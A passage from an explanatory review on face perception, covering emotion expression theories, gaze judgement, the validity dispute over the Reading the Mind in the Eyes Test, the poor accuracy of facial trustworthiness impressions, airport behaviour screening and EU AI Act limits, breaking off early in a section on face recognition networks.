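The two views may also overlap. In *Functional Smiles*, Rychlowska, Jack and colleagues (2017) distinguish smiles that reward someone, build a bond or assert superiority, and find that each type involves a different pattern of facial movements. Classifying smiles by social purpose is closer to Fridlund's view than to Ekman's, but a smile that rewards a friend may also express pleasure.

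In 2019, Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence and concluded that people scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But people also express the same emotion in many ways, and the same expression can go with several emotions or with none, as when someone scowls in concentration. Barrett and her colleagues therefore argued that nobody can reliably infer an emotion from a facial movement alone.

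A facial expression may not be enough to identify an emotion, even if the two occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose, to use invented figures, that people scowl in 30 per cent of their angry moments and 5 per cent of all others, and that they are angry one-tenth of the time. In 1,000 moments, they would scowl 30 times in anger and 45 times for other reasons. Scowling would be six times as common in angry moments as in others, yet an observer who took every scowl for anger would be wrong about 45 of the 75 scowls, or 60 per cent.

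Faces can still help people judge emotion in daily life, where they also have the situation, the voice and what they know about the person. A scowl during a quarrel is better evidence of anger than a scowl over a crossword. Barrett and her colleagues make a strong case against reading feelings from the face alone, which is what nearly all the experiments with masks and bubbles ask people to do.

Posed photographs can show which features people need to see to agree on a label, and which labels they confuse when a feature is hidden. They can't show whether people who feel disgusted make the face labelled "disgust", because the people photographed were asked to make it. They also can't show whether Ekman or Fridlund is right, because someone who sees a scowl and thinks "he is about to hit me" will still choose "angry" if the list has no better answer.

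Researchers also tend to pick the clearest poses. Kim, Seong and colleagues chose 12 of 49 models for their relatively accurate expressions, and Carbon notes that his photographs came from a collection designed to show emotions as distinctly as possible. He expects masks to cause more confusion in daily life, where expressions are fainter and people pay less attention. However, people who know they are wearing a mask may exaggerate the movements of their eyes and eyebrows, and photographs with masks added later by computer don't capture this.

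According to the 2026 review *From seeing to showing*, the long dominance of Ekman's theory may have helped keep researchers focused on how people perceive expressions rather than how they produce them. To find out what expressions signal, researchers need recordings of people in situations where what they feel differs from what they have reason to communicate, such as when someone is delighted but has nobody to smile at. They also need to measure the feeling without relying on the face, which at present mostly means asking people how they feel.

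## What do people learn from gaze and the eye region about another's mind?

People can judge quite accurately where someone is looking, which often shows what that person is attending to. It is much less certain that people can tell what someone is thinking from the eyes alone.

Gaze helps to show what a person's intentions concern, but not what those intentions are. A scowl may suggest that a man is angry, and his gaze suggests with whom. If he keeps glancing at the door, he may be about to leave or waiting for a friend.

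### How people judge where someone is looking

The darker iris and pupil stand out against the large white area of the human eye, so an observer can see how far the iris has moved towards one corner. *Task Dependent Effects of Head Orientation on Perceived Gaze Direction* cites measurements suggesting that people judge gaze direction about as accurately as the sharpness of their eyesight allows.

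Observers also seem to use the overall balance of light and dark in the eye. *Developmental trajectories of head and eye cue integration in gaze perception* describes the "bloodshot illusion", in which darkening the white on one side of the iris makes the eye appear to look towards that side.

The position of the iris shows only which way the eyes point relative to the head. To work out where a person is looking, an observer has to add the direction of the head:

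gaze direction = head direction + eye direction

If a woman's head points 30 degrees to the observer's right and her eyes are centred, she is looking 30 degrees to the right. If her eyes point 30 degrees back to the left, she is looking straight at the observer.

In the 1820s, the English scientist William Hyde Wollaston demonstrated at the Royal Society that the direction a head faces affects where its eyes seem to look. He inserted identical eyes into drawings of heads that faced different ways, and the gaze appeared to shift towards the direction of each head.

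When a real person turns their head while still looking at the observer, the observer tends to mistakenly see the gaze as pointing away from the direction of the head. *Inverting the Wollaston Illusion* explains that this happens because the iris sits further towards the corner of the eye. Otsuka, Mareschal and colleagues (2014), in *Dual-Route Model of the Effect of Head Orientation on Perceived Gaze Direction*, found this bias when observers saw the whole head, and a larger bias when they saw only the eye region.

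An observer who takes account of the head, but not enough, would make both mistakes. In a simplified formula:

perceived gaze = eye direction + w × head direction

Here w is a weight between 0 and 1, and directions to the right are positive. With an invented weight of 0.8, the gaze in a drawing with centred eyes and a head pointing 30 degrees to the right appears to point 24 degrees to the right, shifted towards the head. For the woman looking straight at the observer, the sum is −30 + 24, so she appears to look 6 degrees to the left. If only her eye region is visible, the observer has less evidence about her head and might give it a weight of 0.6, which doubles the error to 12 degrees.

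Covering the rest of the head can make people worse at judging where someone is looking, even when the eyes are fully visible. If dark sunglasses hide the eyes, an observer will misjudge the direction of gaze whenever the wearer looks to one side without turning their head.

### Does gaze change how anger and fear look?

The psychologists Reginald Adams and Robert Kleck proposed that some expressions go with direct gaze and others with averted gaze. Anger and direct gaze both suggest that someone is about to approach, while fear and averted gaze both suggest that someone wants to get away. The pairings also make sense as warnings, because an angry person who looks at the observer may be about to attack, and a frightened person who looks to one side may have seen a danger there.

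In a 2003 study, people recognised anger faster in faces with direct gaze, and fear faster in faces with averted gaze. In a 2005 study by the same researchers, faces looked angrier or more joyful with direct gaze, and more fearful or sadder with averted gaze.

Later results were mixed. Thomas, von Castell and Hecht (2022), in *How facial masks alter the interaction of gaze direction, head orientation, and emotion recognition*, review studies in which the effect depended on the photographs and the task, and tended to be larger when the expressions were hard to make out. In one experiment that also varied head direction, gaze did not interfere with judgements of expression.

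Some other studies found that people recognise expressions better when the gaze is direct. This may be because direct gaze holds the observer's attention on the face. Both this explanation and Adams and Kleck's predict that direct gaze will help people recognise anger, but only the attention explanation predicts that it will also help them recognise fear.

### Gaze, head direction and masks together

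Thomas and colleagues tested gaze, head direction and masks together. They used 180 photographs of four people, each showing anger, fear, happiness, sadness and a neutral expression. In each photograph, the head faced the camera or pointed 45 degrees to one side, and the eyes were centred or pointed 13 degrees to one side. Thirty-nine adults chose one of eight labels for each expression, and 45 others did the same after the researchers digitally added surgical masks.

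Overall, people recognised 85 per cent of expressions without masks and about 76 per cent with them. Masks lowered accuracy by about 30 percentage points for sadness and 15 for anger, but only about 3 for happiness. People recognised neutral expressions slightly better on masked faces, perhaps because there was less of the face to over-interpret.

The table shows how accuracy changed when the eyes pointed to one side instead of being centred, in percentage points.

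| Expression | No mask, eyes left | No mask, eyes right | Mask, eyes left | Mask, eyes right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear | +1 | +9 | +15 | +20 |
| Anger | No significant effect | No significant effect | −16 | −2 |
| Sadness | −7 | −3 | −17 | −6 |
| Neutral | −13 | −11 | −12 | −7 |

People recognised happiness easily, and gaze made no significant difference with or without a mask. Thomas and colleagues conclude that people rely more on gaze when an expression is unclear, whether or not gaze helps them.

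The results for fear support Adams and Kleck's account, because people recognised fear better when the eyes were averted, especially in masked faces. The results for anger only partly support it, since gaze affected recognition only in masked faces, and almost entirely when the eyes pointed left. The results for sadness contradict it, because Adams and Kleck had linked sadness with averted gaze, but people recognised sadness better when the eyes were centred.

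However, the experiment does not isolate the effect of eye contact. "Centred" eyes were centred relative to the head, so in two-thirds of the photographs with centred eyes, the person was looking 45 degrees away from the viewer. The person appeared to make eye contact only when the eyes were centred and the head faced the camera.

Averted eyes might also have made people more likely to answer "fear" without helping them recognize fear. That would raise the score for fearful faces and lower it for sad and neutral ones, which is roughly what happened. To rule this out, researchers would need to check how often people called other faces fearful when the eyes were averted.

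Turning the head did not significantly affect accuracy for unmasked faces. When the faces were masked, people recognised happy and neutral ones slightly better with the head turned. Thomas and colleagues suggest that the wrinkles a smile produces at the outer corners of the eyes may be easier to see from the side.

Participants also marked on a diagram where each person seemed to be looking and which way the head pointed. Masks made no significant difference to either judgement, although they can make an emotion much harder to recognise. The errors in judging gaze did not all fit the simple formula, because when the head was turned by 45 degrees, the perceived gaze moved towards the head's direction instead of away from it.

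### The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test

The best-known test of whether people can tell more from someone's eyes than where they are looking is the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues published the current version in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of the eye region, each with four words such as "playful" or "despondent". Test-takers pick the word that best describes what the person in the photograph is thinking or feeling.

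The Reading the Mind in the Eyes test was meant to measure adults' theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people think and feel, and to detect difficulties with it in autistic people. *A Maternal Influence on Reading the Mind in the Eyes* says the test showed only the eyes because earlier research had found that adults recognised complex mental states as well from the eyes as from the whole face. Autistic adults had done especially poorly with the eyes alone.

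Researchers have used the test in more than 1,500 studies and with people from over 75 clinical groups, and have started giving it to AI models.

The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, an article by critics of the test, describes how the test's creators chose the answers. They took photographs from magazines, picked one "correct" word and three "incorrect" ones for each, and showed each photograph to eight judges. They kept the words if at least five judges chose the "correct" one and no more than two chose the same "incorrect" one. Otherwise they changed the words and tried again with new judges, until 40 photographs passed.

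The researchers then showed the 40 photographs to 225 people. They kept a photograph if at least half of the people chose the "correct" word and no more than a quarter chose the same wrong one. Thirty-six passed.

### What does a correct answer show?

A correct answer on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test shows that someone chose the same word as the test's creators and most people in their sample. Nobody checked what the people in the photographs were thinking, so the answer doesn't show whether a magazine model with a "pensive" look was deep in thought.

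The majority's answer can also vary from place to place. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties* (Higgins, Savalei and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in China in which more than 60 per cent of people chose one of the "incorrect" words for a photograph and fewer than 30 per cent chose the "correct" one. The study's researchers changed the scoring so that the popular answer counted as correct.

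Someone can also reach the correct answer by eliminating the others. People typically get about 26 of the 36 photographs right, while guessing would give 9. Suppose a test-taker can rule out three of the four words for half of the photographs and two for the other half. She would get all 18 right in the first half and about 9 in the second by guessing. Her total of 27 would be slightly above the typical score, although she might never have thought of the right word by looking at the eyes.

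People may choose the correct answer for one of the test's photographs only because it seems the least bad of the four options. The options are "aghast", "baffled", "distrustful" and "terrified", and the correct answer is "distrustful". But in a 2011 study, people who saw the photograph without any words rated its expression as positive on average.

In 2019, Nicole Betz and colleagues had people describe the eyes in their own words. Fewer than 10 per cent of their answers were close in meaning to the "correct" word, and only about 40 per cent matched it in being positive, negative or neutral. When people choose from the list, they pick the correct word about 70 per cent of the time.

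A defender of the test could call this comparison unfair, because it is harder to come up with a particular word than to recognise it in a list. Two people might also see the same thing and describe it differently. These points may explain much of the gap between 10 and 70 per cent, but they explain the 40 per cent less easily, since someone who picked "positive", "negative" or "neutral" at random would match the correct word a third of the time.

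In *Words matter when inferring emotions* (2023), 64 German speakers first described pictures in their own words and then chose from lists. The lists increased agreement with the expected answers for the Eyes Test, and also for still and moving emoji and films of whole human faces. So the problem with the Eyes Test is partly a problem with multiple-choice questions about expressions in general.

Eddy and Hansen (2020), in *Predictors of performance on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, gave 180 students the Eyes Test and a similar one with photographs of cats' eyes. People who did well on one tended to do well on the other, even after the researchers adjusted for their skill at judging age from eyes. Cats can't report what they feel, so a high score on the cat test mostly shows that someone shares other people's ideas about what such eyes mean. The same may be partly true of the human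 test. But working memory and empathy predicted scores only on the human version, so the two tests don't measure exactly the same thing.

### The dispute over the test's validity

A test is valid for a given purpose if its scores measure what researchers take them to measure. In 2024, Wendy Higgins and three colleagues published a review of 1,461 studies that had used the Eyes Test. They looked for six kinds of evidence:

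- whether answers to different questions agree with one another
- whether people get similar scores when they retake the test
- whether the pattern of answers fits the number of abilities the test is meant to measure
- whether scores agree with those on tests of the same ability
- whether scores differ from those on tests of other abilities
- whether groups known to differ in the ability get different scores

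Higgins and her colleagues reviewed studies that used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test and found that 63 per cent reported none of the kinds of validity evidence they looked for. Where studies did report evidence, it often fell short of accepted standards. The reviewers recommended that researchers stop using the test to measure theory of mind and reconsider earlier findings that depend on it.

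They also object to a common argument for the test, that autistic people score lower on average. The original study found this with 15 autistic participants. But researchers also cite those low scores as evidence that autistic people have difficulty with theory of mind, so the argument is circular unless other evidence supports one of the two claims. Not every study finds the difference, and some autistic people may score lower because they find looking at eyes unpleasant.

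Murphy and Hall (2024) defended the test in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*. They argued that the review confused whether researchers report evidence of validity with whether the test is valid. They also thought it focused too much on how the answers relate to one another and too little on how scores relate to other measures. In their view, the evidence did not justify abandoning the test or disregarding most of the research based on it.

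*Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024) replies that the review had considered several kinds of evidence, including how scores relate to other measures, and stands by the review's recommendation.

The 63 per cent figure means that most researchers who used the test gave no reason to trust the scores in their own samples. Murphy and Hall are right that this doesn't show that the test fails, since a test can be accurate even if the researchers using it don't report its accuracy. The stronger objections concern what happens when people take the test, such as how they use the listed words, and don't depend on how many studies reported evidence of accuracy.

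*Sty in the Mind's Eye* (2021), an earlier meta-analysis of 61 studies with 8,611 participants, provides some of the evidence that Murphy and Hall wanted. Scores on the Eyes Test correlated at 0.33 with scores on tests of emotion perception, 0.29 with other tests of theory of mind, 0.25 with vocabulary and 0.14 with cognitive empathy, the ability to understand what others feel. The meta-analysis concluded that the test measures emotion perception rather than theory of mind.

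The difference between 0.33 and 0.29 is too small to support that conclusion on its own. A more troubling finding is that the test is related to vocabulary almost as strongly as to other tests of theory of mind. Those other tests may be part of the problem, since many of them also have weak evidence of validity, according to the critics in The Transmitter.

Some researchers know about these objections and still use the test. *Sources of individual variability in a pragmatic reference game* gives several reasons, including that most other tests of theory of mind are too easy for adults. It also cites a correlation of 0.49 between scores on this test and scores on one in which people explain the thoughts of characters in a short story. It describes the evidence in the 2024 review as "mixed but generally acceptable", although more than half of the estimates of how consistently people answered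 fell below the usual minimum of 0.70.

### Do the 36 questions measure one ability?

If the Eyes Test measures a single ability, people who answer one question correctly should be more likely to answer the others correctly. Higgins and colleagues checked this in nine existing datasets covering nearly 17,000 people. The average correlation between two questions ranged from 0.07 to 0.26 across the datasets and was below 0.15 in seven of them.

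They also calculated each question's loading, which measures how strongly it was related to a single underlying ability. In a typical dataset, a third of the questions had a loading below 0.3, so the ability explained less than 9 per cent (0.3 squared) of the differences in people's answers to each of them. Assuming two or three abilities did not produce a clearer pattern.

Some results were better. By certain measures, a model that assumed a single ability fit most of the data acceptably. In six of the nine sets, people's answers were consistent enough to meet the usual minimum. For eight of the photographs, more than three-quarters of people in every set chose the "correct" word. Careless answers might explain some of the weak results, but widespread carelessness would have made such agreement unlikely. People therefore respond to some of the photographs in much the same way, though it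 is unclear what ability this reflects.

Hafner, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-site psychometric evaluation of the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*, gave the test to 640 American students. The students answered consistently enough, but they did better if they were more familiar with the answer words. For a quarter of the photographs, they rated an "incorrect" word as fitting about as well as the "correct" one. Scores correlated only weakly with one empathy questionnaire. Hafner and colleagues recommend keeping the test but making changes, including using new photographs.

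New photographs alone may not solve the problem. All the eyes in the original test belong to white people, so *Multiracial Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test (MRMET)* introduced a version with people of several races. Data from more than 10,000 people showed that the two versions were interchangeable, except that scores on the new one were somewhat less strongly linked to vocabulary. This is useful for anyone who already trusts the original, but the new version probably shares most of the original's weaknesses. *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test* (2025) presents a larger Russian version that also selected pictures by agreement, keeping those for which at least half of the participants chose the expected answer.

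The link with verbal knowledge may extend to emotion recognition tests in general. In *On the Construct Validity of Performance-Based Emotion Recognition Tests*, Hendel and Brysbaert (2026) had 227 adults complete four such tests. People who did well on one tended to do well on the others and to have more of the knowledge built up over a lifetime, such as vocabulary. But their scores were unrelated to how good they thought they were at recognising emotions or how well they said they got on socially. People may be poor judges of their own social skills, so the tests may still measure something social.

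### What the eye region alone conveys

The evidence about gaze is much stronger than the evidence about complex mental states, mainly because researchers know where the person in a photograph was looking and can measure an observer's error in degrees. People can judge gaze fairly well from the eye region alone, but they do better when they can also see the rest of the head.

There is no comparable way to check whether the eyes in a magazine photograph are "pensive" or "distrustful". The eye region can convey some emotional information, such as fear through wide eyes, and people often agree on which of four words fits best. But this agreement does not show that they can recognise a complex state of mind from the eyes alone. The answers people give in their own words suggest that they often cannot.

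A better test would use recordings of people whose state of mind researchers had established in some other way. For example, they could film people deciding whether to trust a partner in a game for money, and use each person's choice as part of the evidence. Observers would describe each person's state of mind in their own words, some after seeing only the eyes and others the whole face.

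## Which features make a face look trustworthy or threatening, and are such judgements right?

A face tends to look trustworthy if it faintly resembles a happy one, and threatening if it looks both slightly angry and physically strong. People agree fairly well about which strangers look trustworthy, but their impressions are a very poor guide to how those strangers behave.

### Supposed intention and supposed ability

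Oosterhof and Todorov (2008), in *The functional basis of face evaluation*, proposed that people judge strangers' faces mainly on two scales, trustworthiness (whether the person seems to intend harm) and dominance (whether the person seems able to cause it).

They first asked 55 students to write down whatever came to mind about 66 people photographed with neutral expressions. Fourteen traits covered about two-thirds of the roughly 1,100 descriptions. Another 327 people then rated the faces on those traits and on dominance. The ratings overlapped so heavily that a single scale from good to bad accounted for 63 per cent of the differences in average ratings. A second scale, linked most strongly to dominance, aggressiveness and confidence, accounted for another 18 per cent.

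Ratings of trustworthiness correlated at 0.92 with the good-to-bad scale, even when Oosterhof and Todorov left those ratings out of the scale. In this account, "trustworthiness" is therefore close to a general good or bad impression. Faces that looked trustworthy also tended to look attractive (a correlation of 0.79).

Oosterhof and Todorov had people rate 300 computer-generated neutral faces for trustworthiness and dominance. They identified which changes in face shape went with higher ratings, then exaggerated those changes. Faces made to look extremely untrustworthy also looked angry, and those made to look extremely trustworthy looked happy, although the original faces were all neutral. Faces made to look extremely dominant looked masculine and mature, while those made to look extremely submissive looked feminine and babyish.

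Viewers who saw these faces with the internal features covered still thought the dominant faces looked more mature than the submissive ones, so the outline of a face can suggest strength by itself. They saw no difference in maturity between the trustworthy and untrustworthy faces.

Threat combines the two scales. Ratings of threat correlated at −0.65 with trustworthiness and 0.68 with dominance, and the model gives both equal weight:

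threat = (dominance − trustworthiness) / √2

Dominance, trustworthiness and threat are all measured in standard deviations from the average face. A face one standard deviation above average in dominance and one below in trustworthiness has a threat score of 2/√2, or about 1.4. A face one standard deviation below average in both has a threat score of 0, because the person looks ill-intentioned but too weak to do much harm.

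Oosterhof and Todorov explain these impressions as overgeneralisation. People need to notice when someone is angry, so they may react to a neutral face with naturally low eyebrows as if the person were slightly angry. This would explain why people form impressions so quickly and why those impressions can be wrong.

The two scales may not cover everything. Sutherland et al. cite studies that used more varied, natural photographs and found a third scale, youthful attractiveness, as well as the same two. Oosterhof and Todorov also accept that people use other scales for particular decisions. Voters, for example, seem to care more about whether a politician looks competent.

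### Which parts of the face matter?

Oosterhof and Todorov's model changes the shape of the whole face at once. Robinson and colleagues instead used Bubbles, which leaves the shape unchanged. The table shows which regions affected ratings of their computer-generated male faces, each seen through 50 bubbles.

| What was visible | Level of detail (cycles per face) | Effect on ratings |
|---|---|---|
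| Eyes | 18.5 to 74 | More trustworthy |
| Mouth | 4.6 to 18.5, and 37 to 74 | More trustworthy |
| Eyes and eyebrows | 4.6 to 18.5 | More dominant |
| Mouth | 4.6 to 18.5 | Less dominant |
| Jaw, on the left | 2.3 to 9.3 | Less dominant |

Fine detail in the eyes made a man look more trustworthy, while the coarser pattern of his eyes and eyebrows made him look more dominant, so the same region can affect both judgements.

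No part of the face made people look less trustworthy when visible. This is odd, because lowered eyebrows signal anger and angry-looking faces seem untrustworthy. Robinson and colleagues suggest that people may check the eyes for anger and feel reassured when they find none, as they would in neutral faces. Alternatively, visible eyes may feel like eye contact. Repeating the experiment with slightly angry faces would help distinguish between these explanations, since only the first clearly predicts that showing the eyes would lower trust.

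When Robinson and colleagues adjusted the contrast of the eye and mouth regions in nearly complete faces, ratings moved in the expected directions. The photographs of real people came from the public databases of four US states' corrections departments, and changing the contrast made the same offender look more or less trustworthy. However, the adjustment also made the skin look smooth in the trustworthy versions and blemished in the untrustworthy ones. Healthy-looking skin makes people seem more trustworthy, so the eyes and mouth may not fully explain the change in ratings.

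In *Reverse Correlating Social Face Perception*, Dotsch and Todorov (2012) used a version of reverse correlation in which participants repeatedly saw two copies of one face, each with different speckle, and picked the one that looked more trustworthy, untrustworthy, dominant or submissive. Averaging the chosen pictures produced a face that other people also saw as having the intended trait. According to Robinson and colleagues, the eyes, eyebrows and mouth influenced judgements of trustworthiness, and the eyebrows and jaw influenced judgements of dominance.

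The two methods agree well, even though speckle changes the apparent shape of features and Bubbles does not, but the mouth affected judgements of dominance only in the Bubbles experiment. Dotsch and Todorov used a single base face, so their finer results may partly reflect that face.

The whites of the eyes may also matter. PsyPost's *People judge faces with more visible eye whites as more trustworthy* describes an experiment with 162 American adults in which the researchers changed only how much of the white was visible in each face.

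### Masks, sunglasses and trust

If visible eyes and mouths make people look trustworthy, covering either should lower trust. Bennetts and colleagues tested this with 135 people in the UK, who rated 60 faces from 1 to 7 on three traits. These are the average ratings, combined across the study's three rounds in 2020 and 2021:

| Trait | Nothing covered | Mask | Sunglasses | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
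| Trustworthiness | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Competence | 4.3 | 4.6 | 3.7 | 3.7 |
| Attractiveness | 3.5 | 3.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Sunglasses lowered all three ratings. A mask alone did not significantly change trustworthiness ratings, and it slightly raised competence ratings. It lowered trustworthiness ratings only when the person also wore sunglasses.

This pattern would make sense if seeing the eyes can make up for not seeing the mouth, but not vice versa. But Bennetts and colleagues did not include a neutral covering, such as a grey bar over the eyes, so people may have distrusted the sunglasses themselves. Graham and Ritchie had earlier found that sunglasses lowered trust but ordinary spectacles did not, so eyewear in general is not the cause. People might still associate dark glasses with having something to hide.

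During the pandemic, wearing a mask may also have looked considerate, which could have offset some of the trust lost by hiding the mouth. An average can also obscure opposite effects on different faces. Marini and others found that opaque masks raised the ratings of people who otherwise looked untrustworthy, while transparent masks made no significant difference.

### Masks and threat

The effect of a mask on perceived threat depends on the expression underneath. Grahlow, Rupp and Derntl (2022), in *The impact of face masks on emotion recognition performance and perception of threat*, asked 790 people to rate faces from 0 (not threatening at all) to 100. Half the faces each person saw had a digitally added surgical mask. Two other groups, each of nearly 400 people, saw control versions that were cropped just below the eyes or had a skin-coloured patch over the nose and mouth.

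The table shows how each covering changed perceived threat compared with uncovered faces.

| Expression | Mask | Upper face only | Skin-coloured patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | Less threatening | Less threatening | Less threatening |
| Happiness | More threatening | More threatening | More threatening |
| Sadness | More threatening | More threatening | No significant change |
| Disgust | More threatening | No significant change | No significant change |
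| Fear | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |

(The paper's results for neutral faces contradict one another. They rank masked faces above patched ones and patched ones above uncovered ones, yet include no significant difference between masked and uncovered faces.)

All three coverings made angry faces look less threatening and happy faces more threatening, most likely because all three hid the mouth. Without bared teeth or a smile, both expressions are weaker, so observers' impressions of threat become less extreme.

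Disgust is the expression for which the mask itself most plausibly made faces look more threatening. But Grahlow and colleagues suggest that the difference may instead arise because the control versions left some of the wrinkling around the nose visible, while the mask hid it. People also recognised disgust much less well behind the mask than in either control version, and often mistook it for anger. Misreading the emotion cannot explain the whole effect, though, because masked disgust still looked more threatening when the researchers counted only the faces that people had labelled correctly.

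The comparison with the control versions has another weakness. Participants rated the masked faces in spring 2020 and the control versions that autumn, after people had had months to get used to masks and the pandemic.

### Agreement is not accuracy

Psychologists often report strong agreement about who looks trustworthy, usually based on average ratings from large groups. Two individuals may agree much less.

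Rule, Krendl and colleagues (2013), in *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces*, provide an example. In one group of about 40 students, the ratings of any two students correlated at only 0.24 on average. The reliability of an average of n people's ratings, when pairs of people correlate at r, is

reliability = n × r / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With n = 40 and r = 0.24, this comes to 9.6/10.36, or 0.93, close to the 0.92 that Rule and colleagues reported. A second group of 40 students would rank the faces in nearly the same order, although any two students would often disagree.

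As with the Eyes Test, raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong. To measure accuracy, researchers need to compare the ratings with something the people in the photographs have done.

### Do trustworthy-looking people behave better?

*Accuracy in Facial Trustworthiness Impressions* (Foo, Sutherland and colleagues, 2022) combined the available studies in two meta-analyses. Across faces, the correlation between how trustworthy people looked and how trustworthy they were was 0.14. Across observers, accuracy was better than chance, with an effect size of 0.27. Observers judged aggressiveness and sexual unfaithfulness more accurately than honesty, criminality or repayment of money.

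A correlation of 0.14 means that looks account for about 2 per cent of the variation in behaviour (0.14 squared). If half of a group are honest and an observer calls half of the group honest, an observer with this correlation would be right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by tossing a coin. Foo and colleagues conclude that such modest accuracy is unlikely to be useful in practice.

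In *Can people detect the trustworthiness of strangers based on their facial appearance?*, Jaeger, Oud and colleagues (2022) tested the accuracy of such judgements with real money. In their game, a player could send 10 Swiss francs to a stranger. The experimenters tripled the money, and the stranger decided how much of the 30 francs to return. Thirty-one strangers had already made their decisions and been photographed. On average, they returned 6.78 francs, so trusting them lost money.

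Fifty-six players saw the original photographs. They sent money more often to people they thought looked trustworthy, but this did not help them:

| Strategy over 31 rounds | Earnings from the money at stake |
|---|---|
| Never trust | 310 francs |
| Trust at random | 260 francs |
| What players earned on average | 257 francs |
| Always trust | 210 francs |

Another 75 players saw photographs that the researchers had subtly altered to look more or less trustworthy, and the alterations affected whom they trusted. In a second experiment, 266 people earned more if they correctly guessed how much each stranger had returned. Their guesses were unrelated to the real amounts, whether or not they could see the stranger's hair.

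Jaeger and colleagues conclude that people cannot detect trustworthiness from the face alone. Their results are strong evidence against any large ability to do so, but they do not contradict the meta-analysis. With only 31 faces, a correlation must be about 0.36 to reach statistical significance by the usual test, so the study could easily miss a true correlation of 0.14. The strangers also all came from one university's participant pool.

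Some of the earlier, more positive evidence has problems. Several studies that found accuracy of about 55 per cent used the same set of photographs. Some chose the photographs that earlier viewers had judged most accurately, which made success likely.

### Criminals, mug shots and stereotypes

The belief that criminals have a recognisable face is old. Cesare Lombroso, the nineteenth-century founder of criminal anthropology, claimed that thieves tend to have small, wandering eyes and thick eyebrows, and he testified at several criminal trials.

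People still share an idea of what a criminal looks like. In *Do Characteristics of Faces That Convey Trustworthiness and Dominance Underlie Perceptions of Criminality?*, Flowe (2012) found that the faces people rated as most criminal-looking also seemed less trustworthy and more dominant, in both police mug shots and carefully controlled portraits. Looking criminal is therefore much the same as looking threatening, and it doesn't mean that someone is a criminal.

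An earlier study found that people rated America's most wanted criminals as less trustworthy than winners of honours such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Rule and colleagues suspected that the photographs caused this difference. They had students rate the trustworthiness of 38 Nobel Peace Prize winners and 38 little-known celebrities who had been arrested. Students who saw the celebrities' mug shots rated the celebrities 3.13 out of 7 on average and the prizewinners 4.23. Students who saw media portraits of the same celebrities rated them 4.02 and the prizewinners 3.96.

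The prizewinners' photographs were the same in both groups, but they scored significantly higher next to mug shots. So a rating can depend on the other pictures in the set as well as the picture itself.

Rule and colleagues also found that trustworthiness ratings did not differ between corporate criminals and other executives, or between soldiers convicted of war crimes and military heroes. In another experiment, they tempted students to cheat on a test for a cash prize. Other people's ratings of the students' trustworthiness were unrelated to who cheated. Ratings of their intelligence were related to their test scores, so the method could detect some accuracy, at least for another trait.

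Over and Cook argue that researchers have systematically confused stable features, such as the shape of the face, with behaviour, such as expression, head tilt and gaze. Someone may look hostile because they are scowling at the camera, and a viewer who correctly guessed their mood would learn nothing about their character.

Stereotypes also affect what observers think an untrustworthy face looks like. *Racial Prejudice Affects Representations of Facial Trustworthiness* used people's judgements to construct faces that looked untrustworthy to them. When the judgements came from people who preferred white people, other Americans thought the resulting faces looked more typically Black. If police suspect and arrest people partly on such impressions, criminal records will match the impressions for reasons unrelated to who commits crimes.

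Even a real link between looks and behaviour would not prove that faces reveal character. People may instead absorb others' expectations and act on them, and Slepian and Ames (2016) found results consistent with this explanation. For example, a man whom strangers have always treated as a threat may become less cooperative.

### Screening travellers for hostile intent

The best-known attempt to use such judgements is a US programme, SPOT (Screening of Passengers by Observation Techniques). From 2007, the Transportation Security Administration stationed trained officers at airports to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception. Passengers who showed enough of these signs received extra screening. The officers looked at behaviour as well as facial expressions, so experiments with neutral photographs do not directly test their methods.

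The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, evaluated SPOT in 2013, when the programme had cost about $900 million. The Office reviewed meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and concluded that people detect deception from behaviour no better than chance, or only slightly better. Rule and colleagues summarise research on lie detection similarly, and that research has included law enforcement agents as well as students.

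The Department of Homeland Security had published a more favourable study in 2011, in which SPOT picked out high-risk passengers more often than random selection did. The auditors found that this study used unreliable data and had design flaws. They recommended limiting the programme's funding until the agency had scientific evidence that the signs worked, but the department disagreed. In 2017, the auditors examined a revised list of 36 signs and found no valid evidence for 28 of them.

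Even a far more accurate method would flag mostly innocent people, because attackers are so rare. Suppose ten in a million passengers plan an attack, and officers flag nine of them along with 1 per cent of everyone else. They would stop about 10,000 innocent people to find those nine.

Many people still find it plausible that faces reveal character. *Intuitive thinking is associated with stronger belief in physiognomy* (2025) cites earlier work in which people who believed this were more likely to support facial profiling technology.

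Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. It also bans AI systems that use only profiling or a personality assessment to predict whether someone will commit a crime. Software that claimed to recognise future criminals by their faces alone would very probably break this rule. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime.

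The ban on inferring emotions does not apply when the people assessed are travellers at airports or borders. The Act classes most emotion recognition systems used there as "high-risk", a category with stricter requirements that have not yet taken effect. It defines emotion recognition systems to include those that infer intentions from biometric data, so software that inferred hostile intent from a traveller's face would count as one. The Act covers only AI systems, so it does not apply to an officer who makes the same judgement unaided.

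## Which parts of the face do recognition networks use?

Recognition networks rely mainly on the middle of the face, from the eyebrows down to the mouth. The nose mattered most in some experiments, the eyes in others, and the eyebrows in one. Much of this variation comes from how researchers measure importance. An embedding does not show which part of the face any of its numbers came from.

### Measuring importance

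The simplest method is to cover part of a photograph and record how far the similarity score falls. If a and b are the embeddings of two photographs, and a′ is the embedding of the first photograph with a patch covered, then

drop = cos(a, b) − cos(a′, b)

Suppose that two photographs of the same woman have the invented embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), so their similarity is 0.96. Covering parts of the first photograph might change its embedding like this:

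| Covered | New embedding | New similarity | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | (0, 5) | 0.60 | 0.36 |
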